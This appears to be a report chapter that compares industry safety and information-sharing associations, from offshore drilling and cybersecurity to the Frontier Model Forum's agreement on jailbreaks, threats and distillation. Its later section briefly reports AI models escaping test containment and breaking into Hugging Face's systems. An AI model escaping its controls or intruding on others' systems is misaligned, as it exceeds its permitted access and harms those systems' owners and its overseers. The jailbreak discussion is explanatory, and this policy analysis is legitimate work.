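In January 2011, the national Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the disaster, recommended that the industry create a safety institute modelled on INPO. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes an institute that would audit companies, starting with the riskiest wells, using its own staff and experts borrowed from other companies. It would share its findings across the industry, and companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The commission also pointed out that the government could make participation a condition of drilling on the outer continental shelf, because it owns the oil there.

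The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's technical standards and lobbies for it. For years, API had opposed a federal rule requiring companies to have a full safety management system. An industry representative told the commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Because the government had adopted many API standards as regulations, weaknesses in those standards also weakened the regulations.

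The industry's safety record in Europe suggested that it could do better in the United States. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both.

The commission recognised that oil companies would be harder to organise than nuclear utilities because they are more varied, worry about antitrust law and compete on technology. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal their methods to rivals. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but suggested that only some of INPO's model would suit his industry.

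### The Center for Offshore Safety

API said at the time that it was already developing a deepwater safety programme based on the best practices of the nuclear and chemical industries (National Geographic, 2011). The resulting Center for Offshore Safety opened in 2011 as part of API, against the commission's advice.

The Center does much less than INPO. It accredits the auditors who examine companies' safety management systems, according to Maritime Magazines' *Celebrating Offshore Safety*, whereas INPO sends its own teams. Members can also share good practices and lessons from incidents. The government made safety management systems compulsory in 2010, so the audits have some value, but a company can presumably hire an accredited auditor without joining.

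There seems to be little independent evidence on whether the Center has made drilling safer. Its first performance report, which covered 2013, found no deaths and no losses of well control in the deepwater Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015). This is weak evidence, because a year without a loss of well control in deep water may not have been unusual. The commission counted 79 losses across the whole Gulf, including shallow water, from 1996 to 2009, or five or six a year.

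Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that follows the industry, credits the Center with strengthening companies' management systems and spreading lessons. But it argues that the Center has not gathered the data needed to judge the industry's safety, because voluntary reports are often incomplete or inaccurate. The government's figures have also been hard to use. MMA, formed since then by the merger of the government's two offshore agencies, acknowledges in its *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) that earlier tables left readers unsure which numbers came from operators' performance reports and which from other records.

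### The Marine Well Containment Company

The oil companies moved faster on equipment. BP finally stopped the Macondo leak with a capping stack, a large assembly of valves that a ship lowers onto a leaking well. Few existed in 2010. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion to build a system of capping stacks and supporting equipment. They formed a not-for-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), to own it.

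One of MWCC's stacks is about 30 feet tall and weighs about 100 tons, according to gCaptain. It sits on shore until someone needs it. Because blowouts are rare, many companies can rely on the same stack, so access to it is a club good unless more wells blow out at once than the stacks can handle.

By April 2011 MWCC had ten members, including BP. Its chief executive, Massey, who was on loan from ExxonMobil, told Congress that these companies had drilled about 70 per cent of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009 (Massey 2011, *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*). Each member has an equal share and an equal vote, and agrees to lend the others equipment and other support after a blowout. In 2025 MWCC had nine members, which still accounted for roughly 70 per cent of deepwater drilling in the Gulf, according to AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*.

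A company that doesn't join can pay for access one well at a time. It can also cite the system when it applies for a drilling permit, according to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership*. This suits companies that drill few wells. A one-tenth share of a $1 billion system would cost $100 million, or $50 million per well for a company that drilled only two. Companies that pay by the well get no vote on how MWCC develops the system, but those that drill only occasionally may not mind.

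Companies need this access because the law requires it. In November 2010 the Interior Department announced that it would check whether operators drilling with subsea equipment could obtain what they needed to contain a blowout. Under federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, operators now "must have access to and the ability to deploy" containment equipment. ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* explains that the partners worked with regulators so that the system would allow the government to issue new permits.

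By February 2012, every operator that had received a permit under the November 2010 notice had a contract with MWCC or its rival, according to GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. The rival, now called HWCG, began as a group of companies using vessels from Helix Energy Solutions, which had helped contain the Macondo leak. HWCG's system was cheaper than MWCC's but at first had less capacity. It attracted smaller companies worried about MWCC's cost and their access to it, and HWCG had 24 members by 2012.

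HWCG has since become a close substitute. HWCG's *Organization overview* says it can handle 130,000 barrels of fluid a day, more than the 100,000 that MWCC originally planned for. BSEE, then the offshore safety regulator, counted five capping stacks on the Gulf Coast, three from MWCC and two from HWCG. Some companies have used both systems. PR Newswire's *Statoil joins Marine Well Containment Company* says that Statoil, Norway's state-controlled oil company, had obtained permits based on each system by the time it joined MWCC.

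### Why the equipment held companies better than the label

| Test | Responsible Care | Center for Offshore Safety | MWCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it valuable? | Somewhat, especially to companies with a poor record or a famous name | Somewhat, as a source of advice | Very, because a company needs containment equipment to get a permit |
| Can it keep outsiders out? | From the label, but not from the industry's better reputation | Partly, since general lessons spread easily | Yes, but it chooses to sell them access |
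| Is there no close substitute? | A company can build its own reputation or get another certificate | Companies can run their own programmes or hire consultants | HWCG offers much the same service |
| Can it withhold the benefit safely? | Yes | Not urgent safety lessons | Yes before drilling, but not during a blowout |

Responsible Care does best on the test that causes INPO most trouble, which is whether an association can expel a member safely. Taking a logo away from a company does not make its plants more dangerous, so the association could have expelled its worst polluters without adding to the risk. But expulsion probably wouldn't have hurt a company much, because it would still have benefited from any improvement in the industry's image. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can also enjoy the gains from lobbying without joining.

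MWCC's equipment is far more valuable, but without a legal duty, some drillers would probably not have paid for it. Representatives of MWCC and HWCG told GAO that the industry would make all its equipment available if there were another disaster like Deepwater Horizon. A company that had paid nothing could therefore still expect help, because every other driller would want the leak stopped.

The permit rule deals with this by moving the decision to before drilling, when refusing help is safe. A company without a containment contract doesn't get a permit, so it never drills the well that might blow out. The loss is also immediate and certain because the company can't start work, whereas a company that loses a label can only guess how many customers will notice.

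The evidence suggests that equipment tied to a legal duty holds companies more firmly than a logo does, though this seems to be mostly because of the duty. The duty also ties companies to the equipment rather than to the association. A driller that fell out with MWCC's members could pay by the well or join HWCG. As with nuclear training accreditation, the law requires a result and leaves companies more than one way to achieve it.

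MWCC would also find it hard to use its equipment to make members drill more carefully. It has opened membership to every operator in the Gulf. If it began refusing companies it considered reckless, they could complain that their largest competitors were keeping them out of the market, and antitrust regulators might well agree. Its services mostly deal with the aftermath of a blowout, so keeping companies under contract doesn't by itself make accidents less likely.

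The duty also depends on how well the government checks that companies meet it. In 2012 GAO found that officials were reviewing containment plans with a one-page checklist. One item was whether a plan dealt adequately with removing debris, but the checklist did not define "adequately". Officials had run only two surprise drills that included containing a blown-out well, and had not set a timetable for more.

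An association of AI developers could create its own version of Responsible Care in a few months, and the companies most eager to display the label might again be those that would gain most from looking careful. The association could not create an equivalent of the permit rule by itself. King and Lenox similarly thought INPO may have succeeded because the NRC supported it and could punish companies that did not cooperate.

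## Cybersecurity clubs that require members to share threat intelligence

Information about a cyberattack can go stale within days, unlike a capping stack, which can sit on shore for years without losing its value. Although no law requires them to join, a group of competing security companies has formed an association to share such information. Members must keep contributing to keep receiving it.

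### What threat intelligence is and why it goes stale

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces that let defenders recognise them. The simplest kind is an indicator of compromise, such as the internet address of a server that attackers use, or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file's contents, that identifies the file. A firewall or antivirus program can block whatever matches a known indicator, even if nobody has yet worked out what the attack is for.

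Jenkins (2022), in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, sorts this information into four levels.

| Level | Example | A decision it helps with | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The hash of a malicious file | Should a security tool let this traffic through? | Immediately |
| Tactical | Details of a particular attack that may be coming | Should we change a security setting today? | Short term |
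| Operational | The tools and procedures that attackers use | How often should we patch our networks? | Medium term |
| Strategic | A new adversary is targeting the industry | Should we change our view of the risk? | Long term |

Technical indicators become outdated fastest because attackers can replace them easily. Changing a single character in a malicious file gives it a new hash, and renting a new server takes minutes. In *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* (2015), the security company Palo Alto Networks cited an estimate that attackers created about a million unique pieces of malware a day. Attackers change their habits more slowly, so a description of how a group works stays useful for longer.

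Publication also reduces the value of what defenders know, because it alerts the attackers, who can change their methods, and gives other criminals something to copy. Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks said in *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025) that copycats typically start 48 to 72 hours after someone publishes an attack technique. However, the British government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* points out that reports shared very quickly may be wrong.

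Nuclear incident reports stay useful much longer than threat indicators, which may be almost worthless to a security company that gets them a week late. A report on a stuck relief valve can still help an operator decades later, so an operator outside INPO can often wait for the NRC's public version.

Attackers reuse their tools, so what one company detects can help protect another. Attackers who use a tool against a bank may well use it against a hospital next. Each security company mainly sees attacks on its own customers, so none sees every attack.

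Sometimes it helps to learn what others have not seen. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, security companies assumed that it travelled by email. Fourteen of them compared notes through the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), and none had found such an email. They began to look elsewhere, and WannaCry turned out to be spreading through a flaw in Windows. Michael Daniel, CTA's chief executive, estimated in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* that comparing notes cut 24 to 72 hours off the response. That is a rough figure from an interested party, but the benefit is plausible because one company's failure to find an email would have persuaded nobody.

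### How the Cyber Threat Alliance makes members contribute

Four competitors, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, started the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) in 2014 through an informal agreement, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. It became a non-profit organisation in 2017. *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) lists 39 companies. Governments cannot join, because CTA did not want to seem to be doing a government's bidding.

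Under the original charter, each member had to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. The founders soon saw that this was only 0.1 per cent of the estimated daily total, and that the number of samples was a poor measure of their value. In 2015 the members spent 90 days jointly investigating a ransomware campaign called CryptoWall 3. Each founding member knew something the others did not. But Palo Alto Networks noted afterwards that one partner might supply 100 indicators too common to identify any particular attacker, while another supplied the one that tied the campaign together.

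CTA now scores what members send. A member connects its systems to CTA's platform and submits indicators automatically, with context such as the name of the malware, when the member first and last saw it, and the victim's industry and country. An algorithm gives more credit for prompt submissions and useful context. Members must reach a minimum score each week, and SOCRadar, a member, confirms that this applies to its own class of membership. Members that reach the minimum get access to everything the others have shared. CTA does not allow anonymous submissions, so poor data carries the name of the company that sent it.

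The current minimum does not seem to be public, but it is probably modest. Trinity Cyber, a member for over a year, contributes several thousand indicators a week, according to *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026). That is evidently acceptable, since the company has a seat on one of CTA's committees. In 2023, CTA's members were sharing about 11 million pieces of technical data a month, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*. If the total is still similar, the average for each of the 39 members is about 65,000 a week. So either the minimum is well below the average or the algorithm gives a lot of weight to quality.

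Members also get to read one another's research before it comes out, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, as Jenkins explains in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*. They keep it confidential and use the time to prepare defences. Sikorski called this early access one of the big benefits of membership. When a rival publishes something, his company's leadership immediately wants to know whether its customers are protected, and he can already have the answer.

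Every security product has flaws, and a company could easily use a rival's latest flaw in its advertising. CTA's members have also agreed to avoid sensationalism and to warn a competitor before they publish research on attacks that exploit its product, though the competitor cannot block publication.

CTA can expel a member that doesn't contribute enough, but Daniel told SC Media, when CTA had 26 members, that it had never had to. As with INPO's power to suspend a utility, this could mean that the threat works or that nobody has tested it. Cutting off data to members that fall below the threshold for access is probably the more useful penalty, since it is less drastic than expulsion and CTA can restore access when a company starts contributing again.

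The quota does not make members share everything. Some customers forbid their security company to pass on samples from their networks, and some members share only indicators that they have seen at several customers, so that nobody can identify the victim. Data from break-in investigations are especially hard to share. Jenkins says that CTA does not expect any member to share all it has.

### FS-ISAC, where members can mostly receive

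CTA's members sell security to others, while an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) usually serves the companies that attackers target. Each ISAC covers one industry. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, circulates alerts and analysis among banks, insurers and similar firms.

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, a firm's access to the app that holds these alerts depends on its membership tier and its number of user licences. Higher tiers tend to include more extras, such as places at events and exercises, many of which other members can buy separately. FS-ISAC members therefore get access mainly by paying, whereas CTA members must also share data. An earlier version of the *Operating Rules* had a category for American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion that chose to receive only critical warnings. These firms did not take part in the members' platforms.

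This makes sense for an industry with thousands of small firms. A credit union with two people in its IT department has hardly any intelligence to offer, and a weekly quota would drive out the members that most need help. But without a quota, a large bank with good analysts can read everyone else's reports and contribute nothing.

Public figures on how many FS-ISAC members contribute are hard to find, but there is some indirect evidence from AMTSO, an association of companies that make and test anti-malware products. It runs a shared list of malicious files and encourages members to supply at least 200 new ones a day in return for full access. AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025) reports about 18,500 submissions a week. Thirteen members meeting the target would supply about that many, and some submissions come from national emergency response teams outside the membership. So even with a quota,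 a small group of contributors may supply most of the material.

The associations also differ in how quickly members can use the intelligence they receive. A bank that receives an alert has to read it, decide whether it applies and change its own defences. This takes many organisations days or weeks, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance*. A security company can push a new rule to all its customers automatically. Losing prompt access would therefore hurt CTA's members more than many of FS-ISAC's.

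### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, used a formal model to show why firms might agree to share and then fail to do it. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and each extra dollar prevents less damage than the one before. A firm also benefits from what other firms have learned, if they pass it on. In a simplified version with two identical firms, the protection that each firm enjoys depends on:

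x + θy

Here x is the firm's own spending, y is the other firm's spending, and θ is the fraction of the other firm's knowledge that reaches it. If each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns, then θ is 0.5 and each can reach the same level of protection by spending about $6.7 million.

Suppose one firm stops sharing but still receives information. The other firm then receives nothing and has to spend $10 million again. Half of what it learns still goes to the free rider, which needs to spend only $5 million. Both firms have this incentive to stop sharing, and if both do, each spends $10 million again.

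In the full model, sharing leads firms to spend less on security, and their security can end up better or worse than before. Sharing can leave them all better off, but they will free ride unless they have a reason to contribute. A rule like CTA's gives them one. If a firm that stops sharing also stops receiving, its spending would rise from $6.7 million to $10 million, so it will share. The rule only works if the association can tell useful contributions from padding, which is the problem CTA ran into with its first quota.

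This model leaves out competition between the firms, which *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes. In that paper's model, two firms sell similar products, choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Customers prefer more secure products. Sharing improves security, but it can also harm the firm that shares, for instance if news of a breach leaks and customers leave.

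Gal-Or and Ghose found that close competitors gain most from sharing. When two products are very similar, the firms compete hard on price. If sharing makes customers willing to pay more for both products, that pressure eases and both firms earn more. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that sharing leads firms to invest more in security and investing leads them to share more, whereas in the earlier model firms partly substitute sharing for investment.

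The result would weaken, and could reverse, if leaks were very damaging, or if firms won customers mainly by being safer than their rivals, because helping a rival would then give away a firm's main selling point. But Daniel argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025) that a security company's edge comes much less from raw data than from its analysis and from acting on what it knows. That is probably true of indicators, which CTA's members share by the million. They seem much less willing to share the details of break-ins they have investigated, though this is partly because their customers object.

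### The 2015 sharing law

Companies can worry that sharing threat intelligence will get them sued, break antitrust law or give regulators evidence against them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove these worries. It allows companies to share indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, and it protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, exempts what companies give the government from freedom of information requests, and limits how regulators can use that information.

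The act's antitrust exemption does not permit competitors to fix prices, exchange customer lists or boycott anyone. These limits matter to an association with a quota, which could reasonably explain cutting off a company for failing to contribute, but not for undercutting its members. As a precaution, CTA opens every meeting with an antitrust statement, and members may not discuss prices, products or future plans.

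The act does not require anyone to share, and protection alone has persuaded few companies to do so. It required the government to set up a system for exchanging indicators with the private sector, but nobody lost access for failing to contribute. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators through the system, a small fraction of those receiving them.

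Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. In November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and a later funding law extended it to 30 September 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators were still asking Congress to renew the act for another ten years, arguing that AI had made the need urgent. Companies have therefore gone more than a year without knowing whether the protection will last.

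This uncertainty could discourage sharing, particularly by cautious companies with large legal departments, but it is unlikely to end CTA. CTA's founders agreed to share under a nondisclosure agreement in 2014, before the act existed, and the group was still recruiting in November 2026.

### What makes it costly to be left out

A contribution quota enlarges the pool of shared intelligence, so members have more to lose if they are cut off. It also gives the association a measurable and fairly neutral reason to cut a member off. INPO would have to judge that a utility was failing to respond on safety, which the utility could dispute, whereas CTA can point to a score. But a quota also excludes companies that have little intelligence, even if they are willing to share it.

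Speed probably matters more. Most threat intelligence reaches outsiders eventually, through public reports or commercial services, so the association's advantage is that members get it first. AMTSO says that about 30 per cent of the new threats on its list appear there before they appear anywhere else, so a company that lost access could still get most of the material at least as early from other sources, if it was prepared to find them all and pay for some.

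Early warning before publication is harder to replace, because a report's author decides who sees it in advance and outsiders cannot buy the draft. A company that lost this benefit would also be embarrassed, because it would learn of an attack on the same day as its customers, when its competitors already had defences in place. This may be the easiest feature for an association of AI developers to copy, and the Frontier Model Forum's members could add it to their existing information-sharing agreement.

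Anonymity can bring in the most valuable reports, because a company that has suffered a break-in is more likely to talk about it if nobody will know who it was. But an association can't credit contributions, or penalize members who don't contribute, if it doesn't know who sent each report. It could get around this by letting its own staff see the sender's name and hiding it from the other members. That would work better in a large association than in a small one, where members could often guess the sender.

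CTA can also withhold its data with less risk to its own members than INPO can. If an excluded security company fails to stop an attack, most of the damage falls on that company's customers, some of whom may switch to a CTA member. This makes the threat to withhold data more believable, but also less attractive from the public's point of view, because those customers did nothing wrong. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that sends free reports to network owners, rewards its supporters in a gentler way. Partners who fund it can try new types of report before their public release and vote on which threats it should prioritise, according to Shadowserver (2026), while everyone else still gets the reports.

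Even CTA's combination of quotas, speed and early warning has not attracted every major security company. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google are not on its membership list. They may have other reasons for staying out, but each sees a very large number of attacks through its own customers, so it has less to gain from pooling threat intelligence.

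## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six large AI developers already share threat intelligence, though on looser terms than members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous new capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has not announced a contribution quota.

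### Who belongs and how a company gets in

Members' fees fund the Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to its page *Our mission*. Meserole (2026) told Congress that June, in written testimony titled *The AI Security Landscape*, that the Forum had provided more than $10 million for security research and evaluations since its founding.

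The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release. They must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

A company can meet the capability requirement without matching the newest models, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Meserole has testified that foreign models match American ones after four to six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A company that far behind should still meet the capability requirement. This could include some of the Chinese companies that Forum members accuse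 of copying their models, although the safety criteria might well keep them out.

The most notable American company outside the Forum is SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI has ever applied. No start-ups or smaller companies are members either.

Applicants give the Forum evidence of their safety processes, but nothing public suggests that the Forum, like INPO, sends teams to check whether members follow them. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan a separate standards authority.

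### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a model for a book club must never reveal how a mystery ends, but does so when a user asks in rhyme. Its developer could pass on the wording, and the other members could try it on their own models.
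- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A developer might notice hundreds of new accounts using the same payment card and sending the same odd request, and warn the others to look out for it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A developer might report that its new model can break into a practice computer network that defeated earlier models. The others would then know to test for the same ability.

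Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models, improving safeguards and creating training data to fix known safety gaps. A company can therefore use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen its own safeguards, but presumably not to advertise that the rival's model is unsafe. This restriction should make companies more willing to share. However, it may be hard to tell whether a company has used a rival's test results only to make its model safer, and the Forum has not explained how it would check.

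Safety is another reason to keep this information among members. A working jailbreak is an information hazard, which is true information that is risky to spread, because publishing it would help attackers as well as developers. INPO's report on a faulty valve is much less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets on dual-use prompts, requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security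 improvements" at member firms.

The Forum has not published how many reports its members have exchanged or any measure of the reports' effects, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or whether the reports have prevented any misuse. One or two companies may supply nearly all of the reports.

The Forum could publish the share of reported jailbreaks that also worked on another member's model, and how long the recipients took to fix them. That would give some idea of what membership is worth without revealing the jailbreaks. A simple count would not be enough. The Cyber Threat Alliance learned from its first quota that a large number of samples can have very little value, and Meserole likewise wants AI developers to focus on information that others can act on.

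### Sharing signs of distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information that could help them detect adversarial distillation.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when another company does it without permission, for instance by opening many accounts under false names and collecting the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the other company releases the student for anyone to download, the original developer cannot block misuse.

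Distillation also costs the teacher's developer money, because the copier can sell a similar product without paying for all the research behind it. American officials estimate that US developers lose billions of dollars a year this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

Signs of copying include account details, the networks that requests come from and unusual patterns of use. Developers could also compare hashes of prompts, which would show whether two of them had received the same prompt without revealing its text.

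Sending such a warning directly helps the sender. If Anthropic blocks a copier, the copier can turn to OpenAI, and the model it builds will compete with Anthropic's anyway. Suppose that a copier targets three developers, that each has a 50 per cent chance of spotting it, independently of the others, and that the answers of any one model are enough. The copier's chance of success depends on how the developers share:

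| Arrangement | When the copier succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | At least one developer misses it | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% |
| All three share, and each blocks what another spots | All three miss it | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| One receives warnings but sends none | Both of the others miss it | 0.5² = 25% |

A developer that withheld its sightings would double the copier's chance of success and suffer from the resulting competition along with everyone else. Free riding is therefore less tempting than in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, in which a firm loses nothing directly by withholding what it knows. Real copiers are harder to stop because they can open new accounts, and different developers may well miss the same tricks.

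A jailbreak report mostly benefits the company whose model has the flaw. If OpenAI tells Google about a flaw in Google's model, OpenAI may gain a little from the industry's better reputation and may hope for a similar favour later.

There is little sign so far that the sharing has stopped the copying. Meserole testified that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. If he is right, the companies' defences failed in at least one important case after the sharing began.

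### How far antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, but judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Warning a rival about a jailbreak seems fairly safe under that test. An agreement to delay new models until they are safe is riskier, because a court could see it as competitors conspiring to limit output.

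Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is compatible with the April report, which covered detection. Each developer can decide for itself to block an account that another has flagged. A joint decision about which customers to refuse would be harder to defend, as would an agreement to limit access to new models for the first few months.

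Companies have little official guidance on what antitrust law allows. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask the government about a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, and by then a jailbreak may have spread widely.

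The 2015 law that protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators might help. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant AI research, but the article in Just Security argues that it does not cover the current AI risks. The law may not last long, since in September Congress extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

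In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect collaboration on six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by China and three other countries. A company relying on this protection would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Boycotts would remain unprotected, according to the summary in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Forum's members could therefore share more freely, but they would not be protected if they cut off a competitor to weaken it.

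Not everyone thinks a new law is necessary. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned their sincerity. But Ferguson was responding to companies that wanted permission to agree on limits to AI development, which would affect competition far more than exchanging jailbreaks does. The debate continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

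Antitrust law probably explains some of the caution over distillation. It is a less convincing explanation for any shortage of jailbreak reports, because members have exchanged them under the same law since 2025. The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage companies from sharing information.

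### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" loosely for everything that companies do with news of an incident. The Forum's May 2026 brief separates it from incident reporting and incident response, which have close counterparts in nuclear power:

| | Who is involved | When it happens | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, and sometimes researchers and governments, telling one another | All the time | Plants entering events in INPO's database |
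| Incident reporting | A developer telling a public authority, usually because the law requires it | Within a set time after an incident | Plants sending event reports to the NRC |
| Incident response | The affected developer, with outside help if it needs it | During the incident and the recovery | Operators closing off a leak |

The Forum's agreement provides for information sharing, but not for incident response or reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to contain them during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stopping the intrusion and repairing the damage counts as response, and notifying the government would be reporting. If OpenAI told Anthropic how the models had escaped, so that Anthropic could check its own test systems, that would be information sharing.

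The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. INPO defends its own confidentiality on similar grounds. The Forum also thinks voluntary sharing works better than formal reporting for near misses, and nuclear plants use INPO's database to share minor events in this way.

INPO expects every plant to report its events by a deadline, whereas the Forum's members choose what to share. A member that hears of no escapes from test systems cannot tell whether none happened or other members chose not to mention them. This makes it much harder to spot trends or estimate how often something goes wrong.

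### The sharing centre that the government proposed

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI security threats, or AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation were to set it up.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that talks on the AI information-sharing centre were continuing and that he did not know when they would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no sign that the centre has opened since. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had also been missing from public discussions of the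 White House's new AI task force.

Some people who already run information-sharing bodies doubt that a new one is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, took this view in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole also told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. Both have an interest in the answer, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress gives their view some support.

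In July 2026 the US government formed a group with a narrower scope, in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, share the software flaws that AI models find, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models. A company outside the Forum might therefore learn about a flaw in hospital software through the group, but probably not about a new jailbreak or a suspected copier.

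### What an excluded developer would lose today

The shared information is probably valuable, though nobody outside the Forum can say how valuable. Every leading developer has to deal with jailbreaks, and avoiding even a small part of the losses from distillation would be worth a lot of money. Warnings about distillation look like the most valuable part, at least for a company whose models are good enough to copy.

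The Forum can withhold the reports themselves from outsiders, but it publishes much of what members learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include free briefs on distillation, the security of AI agents and how to test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum publicly proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. An excluded company would miss the wording of the jailbreaks, the more sensitive datasets and a say in the Forum's decisions.

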